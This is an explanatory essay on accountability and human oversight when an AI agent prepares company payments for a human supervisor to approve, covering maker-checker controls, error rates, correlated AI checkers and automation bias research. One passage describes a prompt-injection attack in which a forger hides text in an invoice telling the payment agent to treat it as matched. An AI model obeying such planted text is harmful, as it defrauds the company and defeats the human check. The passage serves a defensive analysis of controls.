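It is fair to mark the treasurer as accountable (A) even if they never saw the forged invoice, because they chose the system, the volume and the limits. Those choices gave them the earlier opportunity that strict answerability depends on. They may turn out to be blameless, for example if they asked the vendor about bank details and were given a false assurance, but they still have to explain what happened.

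The supervisor chose none of these things. The company can still require the supervisor to say what they saw and did. But they seem morally answerable only for precautions they had a chance to take, such as warning the treasurer or recording which payments nobody had checked. The A in the matrix doesn't by itself justify blaming them for missing the forgery.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) sketches a matrix for drone swarms in disaster response that follows the same principle. Responsibility is supposed to match each person's actual ability and authority. The mission commander is responsible for the objectives and the acceptable level of risk, the operator for monitoring the swarm and deciding when to step in, and management for training and for how the roles are divided. If the operator can't keep up with the swarm, the matrix is wrong to assign them that responsibility,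 even if the roles are otherwise well divided.

### Does it matter that the supervisor agreed, or was paid?

The supervisor took the job voluntarily, and Matthias thought that switching on a machine normally signals that the operator accepts responsibility for it. But this depends on the manual telling the operator what the machine will do. The supervisor also agreed to check 100 payments a day, which isn't the same as agreeing to check 1,200.

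The supervisor might also have agreed to the new workload. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* warns that "induced acceptance" and acceptance through ignorance both undermine answerability. A supervisor who is told "keep up or leave" has a strong inducement to accept, and one who wrongly believes that the agent verifies bank details doesn't know what they are accepting.

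Suppose instead that the company openly tells the supervisor that nobody could check all the payments, offers to double their salary if they will answer for every loss, and makes clear that they are free to refuse. If they accept, it seems fair to make them face the board after a loss, and perhaps to withhold a bonus. They are a little like an insurer, who took a premium and so must pay for a fire they didn't start. But the extra salary doesn't give the supervisor more time to check payments, so it doesn't make missing a forgery careless.

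Agreeing could also be a fault of a different kind. If the auditors believe the supervisor checks every payment, a supervisor who knowingly accepts money to keep up that appearance is helping to deceive them. The treasurer who made the offer is at least as much to blame.

People feel comfortable holding chief executives to account partly because the pay is high, but chief executives also have the power to change things. People with less power often get a different deal. Schmitz and Bryson describe the "public service bargain", a term from Hood and Lodge, under which officials accept limits on their discretion in return for job security and little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. The supervisor at the invented company has limited discretion but no protection from blame.

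## Does maker-checker still work when AI prepares the work?

Maker-checker control protects a company partly for reasons that depend on the maker being a person. Those reasons may not apply when an agent prepares a payment instead of a clerk, even though the supervisor still approves it. The control is still intact on paper, and the treasurer might defend the supervisor's A by pointing out that every payment passes through two parties.

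### Why companies split a payment between people

Maker-checker is a form of segregation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no single party can both cause and conceal an error or fraud. Accountants usually separate four duties:

- Authorization is approving a transaction, which the supervisor does.
- Custody is control of the asset. The treasurer controls the bank account.
- Recording is entering the transaction in the books. The clerks used to do this, and the agent does it now.
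- Reconciliation is comparing the books with something outside them. An accountant compares them with the bank statement every month.

The Center for Audit Quality's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) gives the example of counting the goods in a warehouse and comparing the count with the inventory in the books. Someone who had custody of the goods and also recorded the inventory could steal some and delete them from the books, and the count would still match.

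A second person helps partly because people make different mistakes. If a clerk types $4,100 instead of $1,400, the supervisor may well notice. A clerk who expects somebody to look is also less likely to try anything dishonest, and one who wants to pay a fake supplier has to fool or recruit the supervisor. Even so, the AICPA's *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), a standard from the American accountants' institute, warns that collusion or improper management override can defeat internal controls.

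### What is left when the maker is software

The supervisor and the agent probably make different mistakes, which should help the supervisor catch the agent's. The agent doesn't swap digits at the end of a long day, and the supervisor may remember that a supplier went out of business last year. But a careless clerk often leaves signs, such as a misspelled name, while an AI system can produce a wrong payment record that looks as tidy as a correct one. Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* that such systems can be "confidently wrong". They wrote this guidance for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is funded by five accounting and auditing associations.

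The agent also repeats its mistakes. In one example from Emett and colleagues, a tool that reads supplier contracts misinterprets the wording of a new template as "no discount". The tool could misread every contract that uses the template, whereas a clerk might misread only one. Somebody who saw the results side by side might spot the pattern, but a supervisor who approves payments one at a time may get used to it.

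Reconciliation can catch some of these errors later. In another of their examples, a system that records expected expenses misses a supplier's switch from monthly to quarterly billing, and the accounting team finds the gap when it compares the month's figures with its expectations. But the invented company's monthly reconciliation wouldn't reveal the forged invoice, because the $30,000 payment appears in both the books and the bank statement.

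The supervisor's check doesn't deter the agent, but it can still deter people such as the employee who writes the agent's instructions. That only works if they believe the supervisor checks properly, and anyone in the office can work out how little time the supervisor spends on each payment.

Fraud is also less likely to require collusion. The agent gains nothing from paying a fake supplier, so the company has less to fear from a dishonest clerk. But a forger might hide text in an invoice telling the agent to treat the invoice as matched, an attack known as prompt injection. An employee with access to the agent's settings could get the same result by changing a rule. Either could then succeed if the supervisor is inattentive, without having to approach someone who might refuse or report them.

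### A more accurate maker can let more errors through

A simple formula gives the number of errors that get past a check:

errors passed = volume × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The error rates and reviewers' detection rates in the table are assumptions. A real company would have to measure its own.

| | Clerks prepare | Agent prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a day | 100 | 1,200 |
| Error rate | 3% | 2% |
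| Errors made a day | 3 | 24 |
| Time for each check | 4 minutes | 21 seconds |
| Share of errors the supervisor catches | 80% | 30% |
| Errors passed a day | 0.6 | 16.8 |

The agent is more accurate than the clerks, yet 28 times as many errors get through. Payment volume has risen twelvefold, so even with its lower error rate the agent makes eight times as many errors as the clerks did. The supervisor now misses 70% of errors instead of 20%, which multiplies the number that get through by another 3.5. The share of payments that go out wrong has also risen, from 0.6% to 1.4%. A company that compared only the agent's error rate with the clerks' would think the process had improved.

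To get back to 0.6 errors a day with the same hurried checks, the agent would have to make no more than about one error in every 1,400 payments. If its error rate stayed at 2%, the supervisor would have to catch 97.5% of its errors.

The supervisor might instead check 105 payments properly and release the rest unseen. If they chose the 105 at random and caught 80% of the errors in them, about 22 errors a day would get through, which is worse than glancing at everything. Choosing the riskiest payments would do better than glancing, but only if those 105 contained more than nine of the day's 24 errors. The company would therefore need a good way of predicting where the agent goes wrong. (The formula also counts a wrong date and a $30,000 forgery as one error each, so a company might reasonably accept more small errors to stop a few expensive ones.)

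*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends this kind of selection and warns that sending every agent action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". But it lists financial transactions among the operations that need stricter approval. If the company treated those as a single category, all 1,200 payments would still go to the supervisor. The company would have to separate them further, for example by amount or by whether the supplier's bank details had recently changed.

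### How two parties turn into one

One person can also end up in both roles without a borrowed login, by prompting the agent and then approving its work. Suppose the supervisor misunderstands a discount rule when writing the agent's instructions. The agent applies the rule as written, and the supervisor sees nothing wrong with the result. A dishonest supervisor could deliberately give the agent a wrong rule and approve the result.

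*ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, bars anyone from publishing a version they wrote, even if they have reviewer rights. The system enforces this when the document's status changes, rather than relying on a hidden button in the interface. For payments, such a rule would have to treat whoever instructed the agent as an author. Otherwise the agent would be the only author on record, and the supervisor could approve payments they had told it to prepare.

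An agent can also inherit too many permissions from the person whose login it uses. A senior accountant might be able to add suppliers and approve payments, on the understanding that they never do both for the same supplier. An agent running under their account would have both permissions but might not follow that rule. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes leaving authorization to code outside the AI model. The model proposes an action, and the code allows it, denies it or sends it to a person. The code checks permissions again at each handoff, and the agent may not get around a refusal through another tool or agent. This keeps duties separate as long as the people who write the rules have noticed which permissions conflict.

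It is harder to tell whether maker and checker are separate when the AI writes the evidence for the review. The supervisor might see a summary stating that an invoice matches its purchase order and that the bank details are unchanged. If the agent wrote that summary, the supervisor is comparing the agent's payment with the agent's own account of it. AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. The data sources are useful, but the reasoning may not be, because an agent that has misread an account number will probably give reasons that fit the misreading.

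According to Emett and colleagues, a company is relying on an AI if the AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves the posting using only the AI's output. The company is not relying on the AI if the AI only suggests matches and the person in charge of the control repeats the matching on all or some of the items. By this standard, a supervisor who reads a summary for 21 seconds is relying on the agent. Under the guidance, the company would then need stronger evidence that the agent works, including records of its instructions, settings and model version.

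### When an AI checks an AI

The company could have another AI system check the agent's payments. This system could read every invoice in full without slowing down. But its value depends on its conditional detection rate, which is the share of errors missed by the first check that the second check catches.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems accept the same false claim:

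both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two systems accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the mistakes are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both systems. If the weaker system also accepts every false claim that the stronger one accepts, 5% get past both, so adding the weaker system catches nothing new.

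Actual systems are somewhere in between. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models and measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between their text answers, after adjusting for a tendency to say yes. At that correlation, about 2.1% of false claims would get past both systems in the example, four times the figure for independent systems. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their text, the judgments were more accurate but no more independent, and a second model exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors.

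Buying the second model from another developer may not help much. Under one method of reading the models, pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but their rate of shared errors was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). Under the other method, shared errors were slightly more common in pairs from different families.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports how many of the errors missed in one review were caught in another. The test material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model, with 150 planted errors. In one review, the same model found 56 errors and missed 94. When it reviewed the material again, it caught 8 of those 94 (9%). A different model caught 29 of them (31%).

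The model's other two reviews found 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. Tested separately, a repeat review therefore appears to catch 19% to 25% of all errors, at least twice its rate on the errors the first review had missed.

The next table applies these rates to the agent's 24 errors a day, assuming a first AI check catches half. Rates from reviewing code and tutorials may not hold for invoices, so the figures are only an illustration.

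| Second AI check | Share caught of what the first missed | Errors left a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12 |
| Fully independent, equally good | 50% | 6 |
| Different model, at Song's rate | 31% | 8.3 |
| Same model again, at Song's rate | 9% | 11 |

Running the same model twice leaves almost as many errors as running it once. The case for using a different model is stronger but not settled. Song compared the reviews after the fact, matched findings to errors automatically and could not verify the records of the same-model reviews. Two reviews by the different model also did almost as well as one review by each model, so part of the gain may come from the different model being a better reviewer.

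Asking the agent to check its own work in the same session may be even worse. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct when the same errors appear to come from elsewhere. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of these errors. This suggests a fresh session should help, but it made no significant difference in Song's data.

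Models often fail on the same items and in the same way. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. An AI judge that shares a mistake marks it as correct. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

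Taking a majority vote among many models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

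effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because the test used language questions on which people themselves disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer. But even on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel counted as only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimated that panels of people were roughly twice as independent.

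Testing models in pairs can also understate how often every model in a group is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs predicted. That was only 17 problems, though, and a faulty answer key could explain some of them.

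An AI checker that catches another 31% of missed errors could still be well worth the cost. But the company should measure it on errors that the existing checks have missed, because a general test will probably overstate how well it does on them. A check that works differently may add more, such as a simple program that compares the account number with one the supplier has confirmed by phone. Such a check would also be safer against prompt injection. AWS advises against letting a language model that reads the same untrusted content decide how risky a request is, since hidden text could mislead it as well.

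### What COSO recommends

COSO's guidance on generative AI, released on February 23, 2026, tells companies to treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation" rather than facts. COSO's general framework is the one companies most commonly use to assess their controls over financial reporting, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Auditors are therefore likely to take its AI guidance seriously.

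Emett and colleagues want every AI tool or platform to have a named owner who answers for its outcomes and has the authority to make necessary changes. They add that "Assigning ownership without capability invites failure". This is close to the idea of a truthful assignment.

The RACI chart they recommend covers a system's prompts, the data it retrieves and the rules for transforming that data. The invented company's chart would then have a row for the instruction to pay any invoice that matches a purchase order. The supervisor's row for approving payments doesn't show who wrote that instruction or who may change it. The people who configure an AI system should not also approve its outputs, and several people should have to approve a change to the threshold for automatic posting.

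Under the guidance, human review should be in proportion to the risk, and can range from redoing all of the AI's work to checking a sample of exceptions. In one example, an agent that reconciles accounts posts a match by itself only when its confidence is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it. Important forecasts and analyses must have qualified reviewers.

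Most of this advice would help the supervisor, but it sets no limit on how many items one person may review and no minimum time for each. Emett and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly people clear exceptions and how often they override the system, and Deloitte also recommends watching override percentages. Both measures are easy to misread. Approving a payment every 21 seconds would look good on clearance time even if the supervisor had too little time to check each one, and a falling override rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the supervisor has stopped reading.

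The guidance also recommends comparing outputs across "independent AI models". Because different models' errors are strongly correlated, a company would need to test whether its models are independent before relying on the comparison. The guidance reports no tests of whether companies that follow it make fewer errors.

### How precise does a review have to be?

Auditors have long had to decide whether a manager's review is good enough to count as a control. In the United States, they audit a public company's internal control over financial reporting under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates public company audits. Among other things, they consider a review's precision, roughly the smallest error it would reliably catch. A manager who compares the day's total payments with the budget might notice an extra $600,000 but not an extra $30,000.

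The Center for Audit Quality (2019) lists six factors that affect precision. The questions in the table apply them to the supervisor.

| Factor | Question about the supervisor's review |
|---|---|
| Objective of the review | Is it supposed to find forgeries, wrong amounts or both? |
| Level of aggregation | Does the supervisor look at single payments or at totals? |
| Consistency of performance | Does the nine-hundredth payment get the same check as the first? |
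| Correlation to relevant assertions | Does the check show whether the company owes the money? |
| Predictability of expectations | Does the supervisor know what a normal payment to this supplier looks like? |
| Criteria for investigation | What would make the supervisor hold a payment? |

Auditors also consider the reviewer's competence and authority, the information used, and the steps for investigating and resolving differences. These overlap with the conditions that make an A in the matrix accurate. Time isn't on the list, but a 21-second review is unlikely to be consistent or to include much investigation.

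The standards mainly address material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to matter to people who use the financial statements. A large company could therefore satisfy its auditors and still lose $30,000 to a forger.

According to the Center for Audit Quality, checking that somebody signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence" by itself. The supervisor's 1,200 approvals a day therefore don't show that the control works. An auditor would learn more from which payments the supervisor held, what the supervisor compared them with, and how the supervisor resolved the differences. At the assumed error rate, the agent makes about 480 errors in a month of 20 working days. If the supervisor held no payments that month, the most likely explanation is that nobody was really checking them.

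## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

The calculation for the invented company assumed that the supervisor catches 80% of errors when given four minutes per payment and 30% when given 21 seconds. Researchers have measured catch rates for people who check AI-written code, medical advice and ratings. The results vary too much for one number to fit every reviewer, but 30% doesn't look pessimistic for a hurried check.

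### Tests with known errors

A coding agent usually asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people answer these requests. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, and one request in each session was to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

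Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to support making the automated check the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work may be more careful. But the command was plainly dangerous, and many real errors are subtler.

Experts caught more in *EduPanel* (2026), a test of AI-generated ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but also with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the AI's rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

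*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited and could change their own. Nobody told them that some of the AI's answers were wrong. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In only 48 decisions had the physician been right at first and the AI wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of them.

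These physicians had their own answer to compare with the AI's, but the payments supervisor doesn't, because they see the agent's finished record first.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. At the invented company, where 98% of payments are correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them.

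The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they are evidently willing to disagree with it. They may read a plan more closely than a single command, although a plan also gives them more to object to. The test with the dangerous command is better evidence of careless approval than approval or rejection rates are, because users should have refused that command.

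Users can supervise an agent more closely while approving fewer of its actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users more often let the agent proceed without asking, but also interrupted it more often.

Review counts are also hard to interpret, because more reviews could mean closer checking or code that needed more work. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), code changes proposed by GitHub's Copilot agent received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, while those from two other agents typically got one or two quick reviews.

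*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a risky command, without looking closely. Among the rest, 67% did, which is not significantly different. A supervisor might likewise read every payment record carefully but approve the agent's request to change a supplier's bank details without checking it.

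Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. However, the volunteers were describing their own habits, and the survey can't show what caused the difference.

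### Why reviewers miss errors

The problem is much older than generative AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how companies automating industrial plants and aircraft installed a control system because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was working. Psychologists later studied automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of it. People fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they follow the system's advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong.

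Reviewers miss AI errors partly because of anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgments toward it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so a real system with fewer or different errors might have had a smaller effect.

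Reviewers probably miss rare errors more easily because looking for them seems less worthwhile. If 2% of payments are wrong and each takes four minutes to check, reviewers spend 200 minutes for every error present. If the agent improved until only one payment in a thousand was wrong, they would spend about 67 hours. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this reasoning on an AI reviewer, which looked up more figures when its instructions gave a higher error rate. People may behave differently, but they have the same reason to check less when errors are rare. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, the security chief of a financial technology company described reviewers who get used to approving AI-written code because most of it is fine (perhaps 99%, by his unmeasured estimate), and so miss the one change they should question.

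Attention also fades. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In Anthropic's test, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue might not explain the whole drop, because those who got through many requests may have been less careful from the start. The supervisor handles 50 payments in under 18 minutes, so any effect of fatigue could appear quickly.

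Reviewers can also lose the skill that checking depends on. Bainbridge worried that people monitoring automated plants relied on what they had learned from running the process by hand, and that their successors would never learn it. The supervisor learned what a suspicious invoice looks like by checking clerks' work for four minutes at a time. A new supervisor would see 1,200 summaries a day and might never investigate an invoice properly. The mammogram results suggest that this lack of experience would matter, since the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced.

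*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. The resulting errors did seem more severe under time pressure. People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

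Finally, disagreeing can make more work for the reviewer. Approving takes one click, while refusing usually means finding out what went wrong and explaining a delay. Sterz and colleagues' warning about people who must file a report for every override applies here. But agreeing is sometimes riskier for the reviewer. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. A judge may expect more criticism for releasing somebody who commits a crime than for detaining somebody who wouldn't have.

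### What makes review better

Showing people the evidence can help a great deal, but only if the evidence exposes the error. In the study of skin conditions, the physicians judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. They kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad sources at random, so they couldn't show that the sources caused the difference. But a forged invoice that matches a real purchase order is much like a source that seems to support a wrong answer.

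Explanations have a mixed record. Green found that they could make people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't fix this. More recently, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found larger improvements over people working alone when the AI explained its output. But people may have improved by accepting more good advice rather than by catching more errors.

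Training hasn't reliably solved the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. For some of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Telling people what to look for may also not be enough. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, yet none produced a fully secure program, with or without an AI assistant. Many didn't realize their code was insecure.

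Two results fit the idea that people notice more when they work with the material itself. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied how people use coding agents in practice, found that code written almost entirely by agents introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, compared with about 1.2 times for code that people and agents wrote together. However, the kinds of project may have differed, and writing code with an agent involves more than reviewing it.

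Another option is to add a checker that makes different mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a person might have to sort through many of them to find the 93 errors. At the invented company, a missing delivery record might be similarly hard for both software and the supervisor to notice.

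### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The average hides a large difference. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks and found both patterns:

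| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are worse than the AI tend to overrule it when it is right.

Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI. The 2026 analysis covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies, but found a similar pattern. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35). Only 171 of its 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, and AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, which may have introduced errors. The analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different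 parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only four results on this, too few to tell whether dividing the task helped.

Medical trials point in the same direction. *AI Consilium* reports that access to an AI model made no significant difference to physicians' diagnoses in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), even though the model did well by itself. It also summarizes a 2026 trial in which AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but the trial didn't show that physicians with AI were better than AI alone. The physicians in the skin study were also no more accurate than the system advising them, which used a fairly weak model. As models improve, more reviewers will be checking systems that are better at the task than they are.

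False alarms then also become a problem. Suppose the supervisor did as well as the experts who checked the teaching videos, catching 44% of errors and objecting to 10% of correct outputs. Out of 1,200 payments, the supervisor would hold about 11 wrong ones and 118 correct ones. This might still be worthwhile, because delaying a correct payment usually does less harm than paying a forger. But about eleven in twelve objections would be mistaken, and the treasurer might soon start ignoring them.

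In Anthropic's test, human testers caught few of the errors that the more accurate automated check missed. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of all the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. As far as the company's description shows, the testers had no information that the check lacked. A supervisor who knows the suppliers may have such information, and so could catch more of a system's errors than their overall accuracy suggests.

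If the agent is more accurate than the supervisor, having the supervisor approve every payment is hard to justify as a way of reducing errors. Bainbridge thought a person in this position could only judge at "some meta-level" whether the computer's decisions were acceptable. For example, the supervisor might notice that payments to one supplier have tripled but not know which invoice is false.

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people could do what the policies asked. He argued that such policies give false reassurance and shift accountability from the leaders who choose an algorithm to the staff who use it. Green thinks an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He also wants agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt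 an algorithm. By that standard, the invented company should have measured what the supervisor could catch in 21 seconds before relying on the supervisor's approval.

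## When people and AI fail together, whom do others blame?

A supervisor who misses many of the agent's errors will eventually approve a bad payment that the agent should also have stopped. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how people divide the blame in cases like this, mostly using vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before rating who is responsible. The participants are usually members of the public who take part online, and their answers have no consequences for anyone.

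### Sharing a mistake with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments about bank lending with 1,801 people in total. In the first, 302 people imagined belonging to a two-member team that approved loans. The other member was an AI system for half of them and a colleague for the rest. In the story, an internal audit then held the team responsible for discriminatory lending, but participants weren't told which member had made the mistake. They rated their own responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible").

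People with an AI teammate gave themselves 47.8 points on average, while people with a human teammate gave themselves 40.8. In the later experiments, the mistake was different, and some participants judged another employee instead of themselves.

| Experiment | Who the participants judged | The team's mistake | Points with an AI teammate | Points with a human teammate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
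| 1 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Another employee | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Themselves | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Another employee | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

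(The paper prints the first figure for falsified information as both 64.59 and 65.59. The lower one fits the average effect that the researchers report, so the largest gap is probably about 13 points rather than 14.)

Nyilasy and colleagues think people look to the human for an explanation because they see an AI as having less autonomy, meaning less freedom to decide and act independently. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point gap, which is less than half. Participants also rated autonomy only after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their view of the AI to fit their earlier answer. Neither a threat to people's self-worth nor the amount of "mind" they saw in the AI accounted for the gap.

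The researchers didn't register their plans in advance, and the first result was fairly weak. But three further experiments found the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The slider is a bigger problem, because assigning more responsibility to one teammate automatically assigned less to the other. People might have blamed the human more, or they might have found an AI harder to blame than a colleague.

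### When both should have stopped it

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked participants about each party separately. The participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The main driver steered, and the second driver monitored the main driver and could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

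In some stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. The payments supervisor is in much the same position when the agent prepares a bad payment and the supervisor lets it through. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in a study of 786 people and about 13 points higher in a study of 382. (These ratings combine blame with causal responsibility, because participants' answers about the two hardly differed.)

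The gap seems to arise because people blame a machine less when it shares the driving with a person. A machine that was the main driver got 68 points of blame if its backup was another machine but only 57 if its backup was a person, although it had done the same thing. Participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so they weren't just expecting less of the machine. The machine's rating also included the company behind it, if the story had one, so a human backup seems to have reduced the blame on the manufacturer as well as on the car.

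But people didn't always favor the machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, an erring human got 53 points and an erring machine got 50, not a significant difference. There was also no gap in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people held a person more responsible for an AI's mistake if the AI had a manual mode, even when the person lacked the time or ability to use it. In one of the experiments, described by Dinerstein (2024) in *The Illusion of Control*, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic. They condemned the owner more if the car had a manual mode that the owner had chosen not to use. They still considered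 the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so than when the car had no manual mode. The researchers found similar results for a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and a robot that picked stocks.

The supervisor's "reject" button is a manual mode of this kind. It could lead people to blame the supervisor more for a forged invoice, and the agent's vendor less, even if nobody could have used the button properly in 21 seconds.

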